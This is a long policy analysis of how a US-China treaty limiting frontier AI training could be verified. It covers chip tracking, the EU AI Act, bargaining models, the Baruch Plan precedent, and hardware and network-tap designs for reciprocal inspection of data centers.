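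Taiwan poses the hardest diplomatic problem. China claims the island, Taiwan is not a UN member, and Beijing opposes its joining treaties as a state. Taiwan would be understandably reluctant to let inspectors who represent China into TSMC's factories. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects Taiwan's nuclear material under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States, and an AI treaty might adopt a similar arrangement with inspectors from a third country. Without such an arrangement, the treaty would lack reliable records from the place where most new AI chips are fabricated.

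### The EU AI Act

The European Union already applies the same AI law to its own companies, such as France's Mistral, and to American ones, such as OpenAI. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever the company is based. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many different tasks.

All such companies must keep technical documentation, including how much compute they used for training, with some relief for open-source models. The Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The threshold is ten times the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training, but crossing it only triggers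 these duties, so a European company may still train a model of any size.

The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It can ask for access through the developer's software interface or for the source code. If a developer fails to comply, the Commission can restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the market, and can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026.

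An American company that sells its models in Europe has thus accepted that a foreign authority may examine them. The condition-of-sale argument applies here to American companies, which accept the EU's terms because they want European customers. Unlike export-only chip mandates, however, the EU's terms also apply to its own companies. The US government has not welcomed these terms. At the Paris summit, Vice President Vance objected to foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies.

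The Act would still be a poor substitute for treaty verification. It regulates models that reach the European market and largely exempts research and development before that point. An American lab that trained a model in Virginia and used it only there could argue that the Act didn't apply. The Act also doesn't give the Commission a general register of AI chips or let it station inspectors in American data centers.

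Europe has the beginnings of such a register in its energy law. Data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, enough for a few hundred H100s, must report their energy and water use to a European database. These reports cover much smaller sites than the American reports of 2023 did, though they were not designed to count AI chips. An EU government asked to declare its data centers under a treaty could start from these reports.

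The EU would probably insist on a national security exclusion much like the American one. The AI Act exempts AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether the operator is an army or a private contractor. If the operator also uses the system for civilian work, the Act applies to that use. The energy rules likewise exempt data centers that exclusively serve defense or civil protection. France, which has nuclear weapons and its own AI industry, would be especially unlikely to give up these protections in a treaty with China. European governments might therefore accept equal rules for commercial data centers sooner than Washington would, while keeping their military computers closed.

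## How one-sided deployment affects a rival's willingness to negotiate

A treaty limiting AI training would need China's signature. By the time negotiators meet, the Chinese government may have spent years watching the United States track AI chips abroad but not at home. That could make Beijing distrust the whole idea of verification. It could also make a deal more attractive, because a government short of chips has more to gain from one. Both effects are plausible and could occur together.

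### A simple model of the rival's choice

Suppose a rival has to decide whether to accept checks on its chips before it knows whether the controlling state will do the same. Three outcomes matter:

- M is the value to the rival if both sides accept checks
- N is the value of having no deal
- E is the value if only the rival's chips are open to checks

Let p be the rival's confidence that the controlling state will accept checks too. Saying yes is then worth pM + (1 − p)E on average, and the rival accepts if this is more than N. Rearranging gives:

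p > (N − E) ÷ (M − E)

The numbers below are invented, but they show how the threshold moves.

| Situation | M | N | E | Confidence the rival needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 4 | −6 | 0.625 |
| Export controls leave the rival short of chips | 10 | 0 | −6 | 0.375 |
| The rival's own chips improve | 10 | 6 | −6 | 0.75 |
| The rival fears that the checks hide a backdoor | 10 | 4 | −14 | 0.75 |
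| The checks reveal only a rough location | 10 | 4 | −2 | 0.5 |

A tracking mandate could change several of these values at once. If controls cut N to 0 but the tracking technology also frightens the rival enough to lower E to −14, the threshold is 0.58, barely better than at the start.

If N falls below E, the rival will accept checks even if it is sure that no other country will. Iraq was roughly in this position after the 1991 Gulf War, but China is not close to that position.

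The model covers only the rival's decision, but the state imposing the controls must also decide whether to negotiate. Controls that leave China worse off without a deal may leave the United States better off without one, so they can make China more willing to negotiate and the United States less willing.

### How tracking could make a rival less willing

One argument is that an export-only mandate reveals American intentions. It assumes that the United States could run the same checks at home, that it has chosen not to, and that a government willing to sign a symmetric treaty would have run them. The first two assumptions are fairly safe for location pings, since Nvidia sells the same chips in Virginia and Malaysia. The third is weak, because even a government that wanted a treaty might pass an export-only law to catch smugglers.

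The effect of an export-only law depends on how much more likely a government unwilling to accept matching checks is to pass it than a willing one. Suppose China is 70% confident that the United States is willing. If a willing government would pass the law 80% of the time and an unwilling one 95% of the time, its passage should lower China's confidence only to 66%, still above the 62.5% threshold in the starting case. If a willing government would pass it only 40% of the time, China's confidence should fall to just under 50%, and China would refuse.

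The smaller drop seems more realistic because smuggling explains the scope of the Chip Security Act well. President Trump's speech to the UN in September gave Beijing much better evidence of American intentions than the bill did.

Another worry is that China will come to associate verification with containment. If Chinese officials first encounter location checks as a way to deny them chips, they may distrust the same checks in a treaty, even if the treaty uses the checks for a different purpose. In the model, this distrust lowers E and perhaps p.

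A rival can come to accept a technology it first had reason to distrust. Spy satellites began as tools for finding targets and exposing secrets, yet the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to rely on them to verify arms control. However, each side built and controlled its own satellites, an advantage that American chip features lack.

Tracking could also push the rival toward its own chips. This affects negotiations only if buyers switch because of the tracking and the domestic chips become good enough to raise N. If both happen, the rival needs more confidence before it will sign. The United States also has less information about the rival's chips, because an American mandate doesn't cover chips that a Chinese company designs, makes and installs in China.

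### How tracking could make a rival more willing

A mandate could show that the technology works, because thousands of chips answering pings every day would produce far better evidence about cost, false alarms and security flaws than a laboratory demonstration. But China would have no access to Commerce's records. Unless Commerce published its results or let outsiders test the system, China would have to take the agency's word that it worked. Success against smugglers also wouldn't prove that the system could withstand a government's efforts to defeat it.

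One-sided controls could make a rival more willing to negotiate by leaving it worse off without a deal. For that to happen, the controls would have to substantially reduce the rival's access to compute, and they might. Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips supplied about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025 suggests that effective tracking could have that effect.

It also requires a deal to bring relief, and supporters of pressure tend to neglect this. Suppose that export controls take 4 points from the rival's position and would stay in force whatever it signed. M, N and E would all fall by 4, to 6, 0 and −10:

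(0 + 10) ÷ (6 + 10) = 0.625

Export controls on AI chips help a negotiation only if the rival expects an agreement to loosen them. Amodei's plan would keep the controls on China. Unless the plan's third step, coordination with authoritarian governments, included some relief, the controls would punish China without giving it a reason to agree.

The remaining argument is that controls give the United States something to trade. China would most value access to better chips, which the bans and licenses restrict. Lifting the tracking mandate would be a much less valuable concession, though the mandate makes the bans harder to evade. A president also has to be able to deliver the concession. If the AI Overwatch Act's ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to China became law, a president might have to persuade Congress to change it before offering those chips.

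### Whether an agreement would hold

Aarne and Petrie consider what happens after two powers have joined an agreement, and whether either would gain by secretly breaking it. In their model, a government that detects a violation abandons the agreement too, and both sides then race. They set the value of continued cooperation at 1, and the value of losing the race or suffering a catastrophe at 0. Cheating doesn't pay if:

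U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1

Here U(W) is the value of winning the race, P(doom) is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe for both sides, and P(W | D) is the chance that the first side to cheat wins. In the example, U(W) is 1.5 and P(doom) is 0.1, so the agreement holds as long as the cheater's chance of winning is below 0.74. Fast detection keeps that chance close to 0.5 because the other side can respond before the cheater builds a large lead.

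If P(doom) were above one third, or 1 − 1/U(W), even a certain win wouldn't make cheating worthwhile. (Aarne and Petrie print this threshold as 1/U(W), which doesn't follow from their inequality.)

The two players in the model are alike, but its inequality also applies when only one side can see the other's chips. Suppose American officials would notice a Chinese violation quickly, so that cheating gives China a 50% chance of winning. The left side of the inequality is then 0.675, and China has no reason to cheat. If China couldn't see into American data centers, an American violation might last long enough to give the United States an 80% chance. The left side would then be 1.08, and the United States would have reason to cheat. China would therefore have reason to doubt an American promise it couldn't check, even if the government that made the promise was sincere.

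The inequality also applies to the decision to join. With the same numbers, a leader with an 80% chance of winning outside the agreement would slightly prefer to stay out. The weaker side could expect only 0.27 from a race, so it could offer large concessions, which Aarne and Petrie suggest as a way to bring in a reluctant leader. If P(doom) were 0.2, the leader's figure would be 0.96, and the leader would join on equal terms.

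The effect of export controls is hard to judge because, by widening the American lead, they might make China willing to accept worse terms while making the United States less interested in any terms. The model probably overstates how willing both sides would be, since most governments, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, would rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, its representative on a new UN commission, presented the plan on June 14. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities and inspect or license the rest. No country could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator. According to Baruch's speech (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its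 existing ones only after the control system was operating and the parties had set punishments for violations.

The order of these steps favored the United States. The authority would survey the world's uranium and thorium early on, so the Soviet Union would have to reveal its deposits before the Americans gave up anything comparable. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have collected the information and then walked away. Henry Wallace, President Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only "two cards" to play, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that under Baruch's plan it would have to give up both immediately.

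Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a convention that would ban atomic weapons and require all existing ones to be destroyed within three months of its taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws. In February 1947 Gromyko told the UN Security Council that the American proposals were "one-sided" and served an American monopoly, according to the record of the council's *Hundred and sixth meeting* (1947). He complained that they postponed the ban indefinitely, until a broad system of controls was in place.

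The Soviet plan was no fairer, since it would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone had worked out a full inspection system. Each government was asking the other to go first and risk being the only one to give something up. In late December 1946 the commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept it from going further.

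Stalin may well have refused the Baruch Plan whatever the order of its steps, so the Soviet rejection is weaker evidence than it looks that a one-sided sequence drives a rival away. In August 1945 he had started a crash program to build a bomb. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko's judgment, forty years later, that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". The Carnegie Endowment (2005) adds that Stalin would not accept limits on Soviet sovereignty or a plan that might lock in the American lead, even briefly.

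Stalin's cables complicate this account a little. In November 1946 he approved his foreign minister Molotov's proposal for special inspection bodies under the Security Council. A few weeks earlier, a Soviet scientific adviser had warned that the country's position looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. Stalin may therefore have been trying to improve Soviet publicity when he approved the proposal, and the documents don't show that he expected or wanted an agreement.

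The United States was also a doubtful partner. It feared Soviet troops in Europe and wouldn't give up its deterrent without adequate controls, according to OSTI's *international control*, a US government history. Many American officials thought their monopoly would last for years. The two countries were quarreling over Eastern Europe and Iran. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. They add that the outcome of a single case can't settle much by itself.

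In the model's terms, the Soviet Union had little confidence that the Americans would disarm (a low p) and expected to have its own bomb soon (a high N). Either could explain the refusal, so the case is weak evidence that the sequence caused the failure. It is better evidence that a one-sided sequence gives a reluctant government a respectable reason to refuse, since Gromyko could object to the American timetable without admitting that Stalin wanted the bomb.

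The episode also counts against the idea that pressure alone will bring a rival to terms. Few states have had an advantage as great as the American atomic monopoly. James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, hoped to use it against the Soviet Union, and came to support international control only after he saw that the monopoly wasn't helping him in negotiations. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

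Baruch at least promised that the United States would give up its bombs at the end, whereas the Chip Security Act contains no promise to check American chips at any stage. But the act also doesn't require China to take the first step in a treaty, so Beijing can treat it as a trade restriction, separate from any later treaty.

### What China has objected to

China may be complaining publicly about American chip rules because it resents the asymmetry, fears hidden access to its computers, or wants to protect its own chip industry. Each concern would need a different remedy. Checking chips in the United States as well would ease a complaint about asymmetry, but it would do nothing about a backdoor in a chip in China. Independent examination of the chip might settle the backdoor question. Neither measure would satisfy the Chinese government if it mainly wants its companies to buy Chinese chips.

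On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible security risks in the H20, a reduced-performance chip designed for the Chinese market. It cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. Transformer concluded that the tracking legislation appeared to have fueled Chinese concerns. Congress was still debating the bill, so the prospect of a mandate was apparently enough to make Beijing question chips already on sale.

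The stated reason for the summons was concern about hidden access, which is reasonable for a government that buys computers designed in a rival country. But the summons also suited China's industrial policy. In the following weeks, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, which helped domestic suppliers such as Huawei.

In January 2026 China approved some purchases of Nvidia's H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20 from the same generation. Beijing would hardly have done so if it had believed that any Nvidia chip was an intolerable risk. Its fears may still have been genuine, since case-by-case approval lets a government keep foreign chips away from sensitive work. The approvals also fit a policy of importing chips that domestic companies can't yet make while steering other demand to those companies.

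By July 2026, when senators planned to add the three chip bills to the defense bill, the embassy in Washington was objecting on different grounds. Chow reported that its spokesperson, Liu Chang, warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains and called on the United States to stop "weaponising" trade and technology. In the quoted remarks, Liu doesn't mention backdoors or ask the United States to track its own chips.

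China came closer to complaining about asymmetry in November, after the United States restricted remote access to advanced chips. A foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, accused Washington of economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures but also asked for consultation. "Long-arm jurisdiction" is China's usual term for American law applied in other countries. It implies that the United States should stop regulating chips abroad, whereas a symmetric treaty would extend regulation to chips in both the United States and China.

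| Possible concern | What might ease it | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | Equal checks on American chips | The complaint about long-arm jurisdiction |
| Hidden access | Independent tests or jointly designed hardware | The H20 summons |
| Industrial policy | Probably nothing in a verification treaty | Discouraging purchases of the H20 |

China has also written export rules that apply abroad. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need a Chinese license to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the products' value. Rare earths are metals used in magnets and electronics, and China dominates their processing. Like the American chip rules, these controls applied to goods in other countries but didn't require the same license for domestic sales. China therefore has a version of the reciprocity gap too, and it doesn't seem to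 object to long-arm jurisdiction as a general principle.

Before the rule took effect, China suspended it for a year under a trade truce, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to many subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. This exchange is the best recent evidence that controls can serve as bargaining chips, but it also shows that China's leverage could cancel out some of America's. The United States was still pressing China over supplies of magnets and other critical minerals in September 2026, according to *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026).

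### Chinese chips as an alternative

If Chinese companies could buy domestic chips as good as Nvidia's, American export controls would put little pressure on Beijing. They were far from that point in 2025, when Transformer described Huawei as well behind its American competitors in both quality and scale. China was reportedly trying to triple its AI chip production in 2026. Even if it succeeded, it would have started from a small base, and the number of chips is a poor measure of their combined performance.

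Europe 2031's forecast implies that China's share of the world's AI compute will grow only slowly. But N can also rise without a larger share, because a government that feels secure in its supply may be content without a deal even if it has much less compute than the United States.

China set up a large national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the United States imposed broad controls on AI chips, so American pressure can't be the original reason for this effort. The controls probably sped it up by guaranteeing Chinese chipmakers customers who had few other options. Tracking chips would speed it up further only if it deterred buyers who would otherwise have bought American ones. For companies that can't legally buy the best American chips, the ban matters much more than tracking.

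Some American officials want to sell China more chips to keep it dependent on US technology. In the model, sales raise N at first because Chinese companies have more compute. If the sales also slow the development of Chinese alternatives, N might later be lower than it would otherwise have been. Strict controls lower N at first by causing a shortage, then raise it by encouraging substitutes. With the numbers used earlier, the threshold would fall from 0.625 to 0.375 during the shortage, then rise to 0.75 as China's domestic chips improve.

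If that is roughly right, controls make China easier to persuade for a limited time, and the pressure is useful only if the United States offers an agreement within that time. The current administration isn't offering a treaty that covers American chips, so it may lose its leverage without getting a treaty.

### Talks continued despite the controls

American restrictions haven't stopped China from talking about AI. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York to prepare for President Xi's visit to Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two teams discussed AI as part of their economic and trade consultations, and calls the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". Days later the leaders agreed on the regular AI dialogue and the channel for reporting incidents.

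Because the same officials handle trade and AI, they could in principle exchange chip access for safety commitments. For the same reason, a dispute over tariffs or minerals could delay the AI talks.

The events of November offer a small test. On November 16 the Commerce Department announced its rule on remote access, and China condemned it the next day. On November 19 Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The meeting was friendly, though disputes over AI chips and export controls remained (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Bessent then announced that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

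A new one-sided restriction didn't prevent an agreement on AI three days later, but the agreement required little of China. Biden and Xi had already endorsed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons in 2024, and the new principle, as Bessent described it, involves no inspections. The agreement is therefore weak evidence about whether China would open its data centers to inspectors. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts said the chip rule and an unfinished tariff deal could still strain relations. It is also unclear whether the AI dialogue session planned for November took place.

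Too much else was changing in 2026 to isolate the effect of one-sided controls. The United States loosened controls on some chip sales and tightened them on others, while both governments tried to preserve their trade truce. IANS's *Chip curbs, mineral supplies test Trump’s China diplomacy ahead of Xi talks* (2026) reports that the American side was divided over how far to restrict China's access to technology. Talks may have continued because the controls put pressure on China, because China wanted lower tariffs, or because both governments feared AI accidents. They might also have gone further without the controls.

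The Chip Security Act has not taken effect, so China has reacted only to the prospect of mandatory tracking. Its public statements also don't show how much it values a treaty or how much it trusts the United States to keep one.

Later events could help distinguish between these explanations. If independent experts examined a chip's security functions and found no hidden access, but China still discouraged purchases, industrial policy would look like the stronger motive. If the United States began checking its own chips and China became more willing to discuss inspections while its chip supply stayed about the same, that would be the first good evidence that the asymmetry had made China reluctant.

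## Ways to bind the controlling state's own chips

The United States could start checking its own AI chips before any treaty exists. Congress could extend the Chip Security Act's checks to chips in Virginia, for example, or let outsiders into a few American data centers. These measures differ in cost, in who would oppose them, and in how well they meet the four tests of reciprocity: same rule, similar burdens, similar information and similar control.

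### The same mechanism in every chip

The simplest change would be to require a security mechanism on every covered chip at its first sale, whether the buyer is in Malaysia or Virginia. On the growth assumptions used earlier, an export-only mandate would cover about 15% of the world's compute after two years. If the United States hosts 72% of the total and countries other than China host 18%, a universal mandate would cover five times as much:

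(0.72 + 0.18) × 0.84 = 76%

If the cost of the ping servers also rose fivefold, it would be $12.5 million to $62.5 million a year. The chips in one data center with 100,000 H100s would cost about $3 billion at 2025 prices, so cost is a weak objection.

Chips already have part of the technology, platform attestation, which lets a processor prove to a third party that it is genuine and has the latest security updates. The talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* treats this kind of verification as a way to make data centers more secure, which gives American owners a reason to want it even if no treaty follows. They would probably still object to the tracking, because unlike foreign buyers they would get no easier access to chips in return.

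A universal mandate would close the reciprocity gap in the narrow sense that the same rule would apply at home and abroad. It would also be decent evidence that the United States is open to treaty checks, since a government determined to refuse them would have little reason to pass the mandate. But only the Commerce Department would see the results, so China would learn nothing more about chips in the United States.

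### Opening selected data centers

The United States could give outsiders some information by copying its voluntary offer for nuclear inspections. It would list certain civilian data centers, and inspectors from China, or from a country both governments trust, would choose which ones to visit. If the owners agreed to take part, the government would avoid most of the constitutional problems with compulsory searches.

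The burden would fall on a few companies, and their customers would be the most likely to object. A bank that rents computing from Microsoft may not want its data in the one building that foreign inspectors visit. Security agencies would want to approve the list of sites open to inspection, and they would probably remove the sites of most interest to inspectors.

Even a generous offer would reveal little about the whole country. A site with 100,000 chips holds only about 0.5% of the leading AI chips made so far, and a company could do its forbidden training elsewhere. The offer would be more informative if it included the sites where frontier companies train their models, but those companies also have the most to hide.

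### Parts from both sides

If chips are to report on themselves, China will ask who designed the reporting component. Aarne and Petrie consider adapting an existing security chip but expect suspicious states to worry about flaws that reviewers can't find. They mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards.

The redundant design mentioned earlier pairs two processors, one from each bloc, and locks the device if they disagree. Both processors follow the same specification, so a backdoor in one wouldn't be enough to approve a forbidden training run. To protect the circuit that compares them, each bloc could build its own tamper-resistant enclosure, one inside the other. A country outside both blocs could also trust the device, as long as it believed the blocs weren't colluding.

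Aarne and Petrie suggest that doubling the parts might raise the overhead from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. For a $31,000 H100, that would be about $3,100 instead of $1,600. These percentages are illustrative, since nobody has built the device.

In a cheaper variant, each bloc builds the enclosures for the other bloc's chips, so the United States would make those used in China, and China would make those used in the United States. Each would want its enclosures to be hard to break into because its rival might try. The builder could still leave itself a secret way in, but this would be of little use if the owner never let the builder near the chips.

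Aarne and Petrie think this swap would fail for the processor that enforces the rules. An enclosure only has to keep people out, but the processor controls whether the chip can run, perhaps by requiring a license that expires unless renewed. If China designed the processors for American chips, a deliberate flaw in the licensing could let Beijing restrict those chips in ways the United States never agreed to. Keeping Chinese engineers out of the building wouldn't help, because the processor would already be installed and controlling the chips.

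Someone has to be able to update the rules, which raises a similar problem. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes open-source designs and updates that take effect only if a quorum of the parties approves. With two rival blocs, the quorum would have to include both, or one could rewrite the rules for the other.

Inspectors would also have to make sure that factories build what the designers drew. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one finished device in a thousand very thoroughly. If a saboteur slipped in 1,000 bad devices, the chance of testing at least one would be:

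1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%

With 100 bad devices, the chance of detection falls to about 10%, and with one it is 0.1%. Sampling is therefore a reasonable defense against a secret training run, which needs many chips, but a poor one against model theft, which might need only one compromised device.

Chipmakers would probably object to the cost and delay, and militaries would probably object to any device that can lock. The design would also not cover chips already in use unless owners sent them back for refitting.

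### Devices outside the chip

Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, wants to avoid this problem by leaving the chips unmodified. Cankaya's working draft *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, which researchers discussed in August 2026, recommends putting much less effort into processors that two rival states could both trust. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades on trusted electronics and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

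The draft instead relies on glass. An optical splitter, in its simplest form, is two fused strands of fiber that copy a light signal into two cables. It contains no electronics, so inspectors from both countries can examine it under a microscope. The system would check a data center in Virginia roughly as follows:

1. Every cable into or out of a group of AI chips passes through a network tap that China trusts. The tap computes hashes of the traffic, which are short fingerprints that change if the data changes but don't reveal it.
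2. Only the hashes go to China. A splitter gives the American operator a copy, so the operator can recompute them and confirm that the tap isn't sending out secrets.
3. The operator stores the original data. China later picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the matching data to a sealed room inside the data center.
4. Computers from the United States, China and a third party each rerun the work in that room. They release a short verdict only if they agree.

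Random checks reduce the computing needed for verification. If a share *p* of the records is false and inspectors check *n* of them, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The number of checks needed therefore depends on the share of false records and hardly at all on the size of the data center. At the 100,000-chip site in Virginia, a training run at the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations would take about 0.4% of a month's chip time. If each record covered an equal slice of that month's chip time, about 770 checks a month would give a 95% chance of catching the run. That is far less work than rerunning 99.6% of the month's computing. The estimate assumes that every check of a false record exposes it and that the operator's records also account for idle chips.

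Cankaya thinks the equipment must cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, which contains an earlier estimate by Cankaya, puts the cost of taps on the traffic inside a data center at roughly 0.2% to 1.5% of the total upfront cost, or $10 million to $75 million for a $5 billion data center.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) gives a more detailed design for a gateway at the edge of the data center. Operators could hide messages in the timing of data packets or in the arbitrary numbers that internet protocols attach to them, so the gateway retimes the packets and replaces those numbers with random ones. To keep either side from choosing the random numbers, each side first commits to a secret value, then both reveal their values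 and combine them. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

A gateway at the edge makes it hard to get the results of a forbidden training run out of the building unnoticed, but it doesn't directly stop the run. Monitoring training directly would require taps on the much faster links between chips, and engineers are still testing whether splitters work reliably at those speeds. The system also needs guards, cameras and protection against hidden radio signals. American security officials would have good reason to object to Chinese computers handling model weights inside an American data center, even in a sealed room, because a leak of a few bits could matter.

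A reader of *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, the online version of the draft, objected that none of this helps if a government can build a data center the other side doesn't know about. Cankaya agreed but considered the problem outside the draft's scope and more political than technical. That seems right, and it means taps would have to come with a register of chips.

### Matched pilots

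The United States and China could try this equipment at one small site in each country. Both sites would run public models on invented data, so neither side would risk any secrets. Each country's engineers would try to cheat the system at their own site and catch cheating at the other. At 2025 prices, 32 H100s, 16 for each site, would cost about $1 million in total, and the engineers would probably cost more.

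The 1988 Joint Verification Experiment is a good precedent. American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site to help settle how to verify a 1974 treaty limiting underground tests. The treaty took effect in 1990 with new verification rules. Relations were improving anyway, so the experiment may not deserve much of the credit, but it let both sides argue from the same measurements.

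One-sided tests have already begun. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes its own pilot, which combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200s. The startup Lucid Computing is testing verification methods on racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team attacks these methods and publishes the results, including failures. Because Amodo builds this equipment, the attackers' results will be better evidence of how well it works than Amodo's own optimistic claims.

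An American host should be fairly easy to find. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) recommends giving the US national laboratories, including Sandia's Cooperative Monitoring Center, a key role in technical exchanges with China. It is less clear who would run the Chinese site. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that the roughly 40 attendees of a verification workshop in Berkeley found that China had essentially no community working on AI treaty verification.

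Some Chinese experts might support a pilot. The newsletter AI Safety in China quotes one who considers a sweeping US-China framework unrealistic but favors technical exchanges and "joint or parallel scenario exercises". The two governments' AI dialogue could arrange a pilot, though Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that concerns about access, verification and security could derail such talks.

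Counterintelligence officials would be the main objectors, because a pilot would show Chinese engineers how the equipment works, and they could then practice defeating it on copies at home. But a treaty with China would need a system that still works when China knows its design.

### A domestic duty that waits for the rival

In an interview quoted by Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, Vice President Vance was asked whether the United States would pause dangerous AI development. He said he didn't know, because "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" A conditional duty is meant to address the worry that China would keep going if the United States paused. Congress would write the rules for American data centers now, but they would take effect only if China adopted the same ones.

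Congress has used this approach for chips before. The Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984 offered legal protection to foreign chip designs if the designer's country protected American designs on substantially the same terms. Japan passed its own law the next year. A conditional duty would be harder to pass, though, because it would burden Americans, whereas the 1984 act withheld a benefit from foreigners.

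Congress would pass a law requiring the owner of any cluster above a certain size to register its chips, admit inspectors and install taps. The law would also state the training limit and how many military chips are exempt, because China could otherwise match the civilian rules and move its training to an army base. Companies would pay almost nothing until the law was triggered, although anyone planning a new data center would have to allow for that possibility.

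The trigger for the controlling state's duties should be China's enactment of a matching law, not that law's entry into force. If each country's law waited for the other's to be in force, neither would ever start. Once both countries had passed matching laws, both sets of duties would begin on the same day, perhaps 180 days later. China's law would have to cover chips made by Huawei as well as imported ones.

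American officials could read a Chinese statute, but they couldn't tell from it whether anyone obeyed. Harack and colleagues point out that states can't reliably learn from outside what another state is computing. The duties would therefore have to be phased in, starting with the information that is easiest to collect. The two countries would exchange registers of sites, check them against satellite images and factory records, and then visit sites chosen at random. If 5% of the entries were false, 60 visits would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

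Inspectors would have to guard against staging, such as the fake servers in the Super Micro case. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the credentials of everyone present against a list submitted in advance, confirming that the equipment works, and examining serial-number stickers for tampering. If the visits went well, the president would certify to Congress that China was complying, a Chinese official would do the same in Beijing, and the taps and the training limit would take effect. A president who disliked the duty could refuse to certify.

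Either country could withdraw at any time. The other would notice quickly, because the hashes would stop arriving or inspectors would be refused entry, and its own duty would then lapse. If the duty lapsed immediately, a broken tap could end the whole arrangement. Cankaya notes that a mismatch might come from cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray, and wants both sides to agree in advance on how to find out which. But if the duty stayed in force during a 30-day investigation, a rival with 100,000 chips could in that time perform about 260 times the computing that the draft treaty allows for a single training run.

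A reasonable compromise would be to suspend foreign access at once and keep the training limit for a week or two. Neither side could take back what it had already learned about the other's sites. Congress could also repeal the law even if China had committed no violation, so China might trust the law less than a treaty.

Even so, the condition greatly reduces the risk of going first. In the starting case of the earlier model (M = 10 for mutual checks, N = 4 for no deal, E = −6 for one-sided checks), the rival needed 62.5% confidence that the other side would follow. If both duties lapse whenever either side fails to comply, the worst result is no longer E. It is N minus the cost, *c*, of whatever the rival has already revealed. The rival should accept if:

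*p* > *c* ÷ (M − N + *c*)

If *c* is 1, the rival needs only 14% confidence. The calculation leaves out what a side could gain by cheating before anyone noticed, so the early stages should reveal little and restrict nothing. It also assumes that China prefers mutual checks to no deal, and no condition will help if it doesn't.

According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the two governments negotiated when and how to announce their agreement that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, but neither made its own restraint depend on the other's. That works when each side wants the restraint anyway. A limit on frontier training would reduce the United States' lead, so Congress would probably insist on making it conditional on China's restraint.

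The most likely objectors are Americans who expect China to pass a law and ignore it, and AI companies that oppose the limit under any condition. China might object that Congress had written the terms alone.

### How the options score

The conditional duty offers the best rule but doesn't settle who controls the equipment. Devices outside the chip address control well, but no rule yet requires anyone to install them, so the two approaches complement each other. Pilots should come first, because neither legislature is likely to require equipment that its own engineers haven't tried to break.

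| Option | Same rule | Similar burdens | Similar information | Similar control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mechanism in every chip | Yes, for chips under US law | Closer, since American owners share them | No, only Commerce sees the results | No, the design and keys are American |
| The same, with parts from both blocs | Yes, if both require it | Similar cost per chip | Yes, if both receive the reports | Yes, if the enclosures hold |
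| Voluntary offer | No, the United States picks the sites | No, a few American companies carry them | No, only outsiders learn anything | Partly, inspectors choose from an American list |
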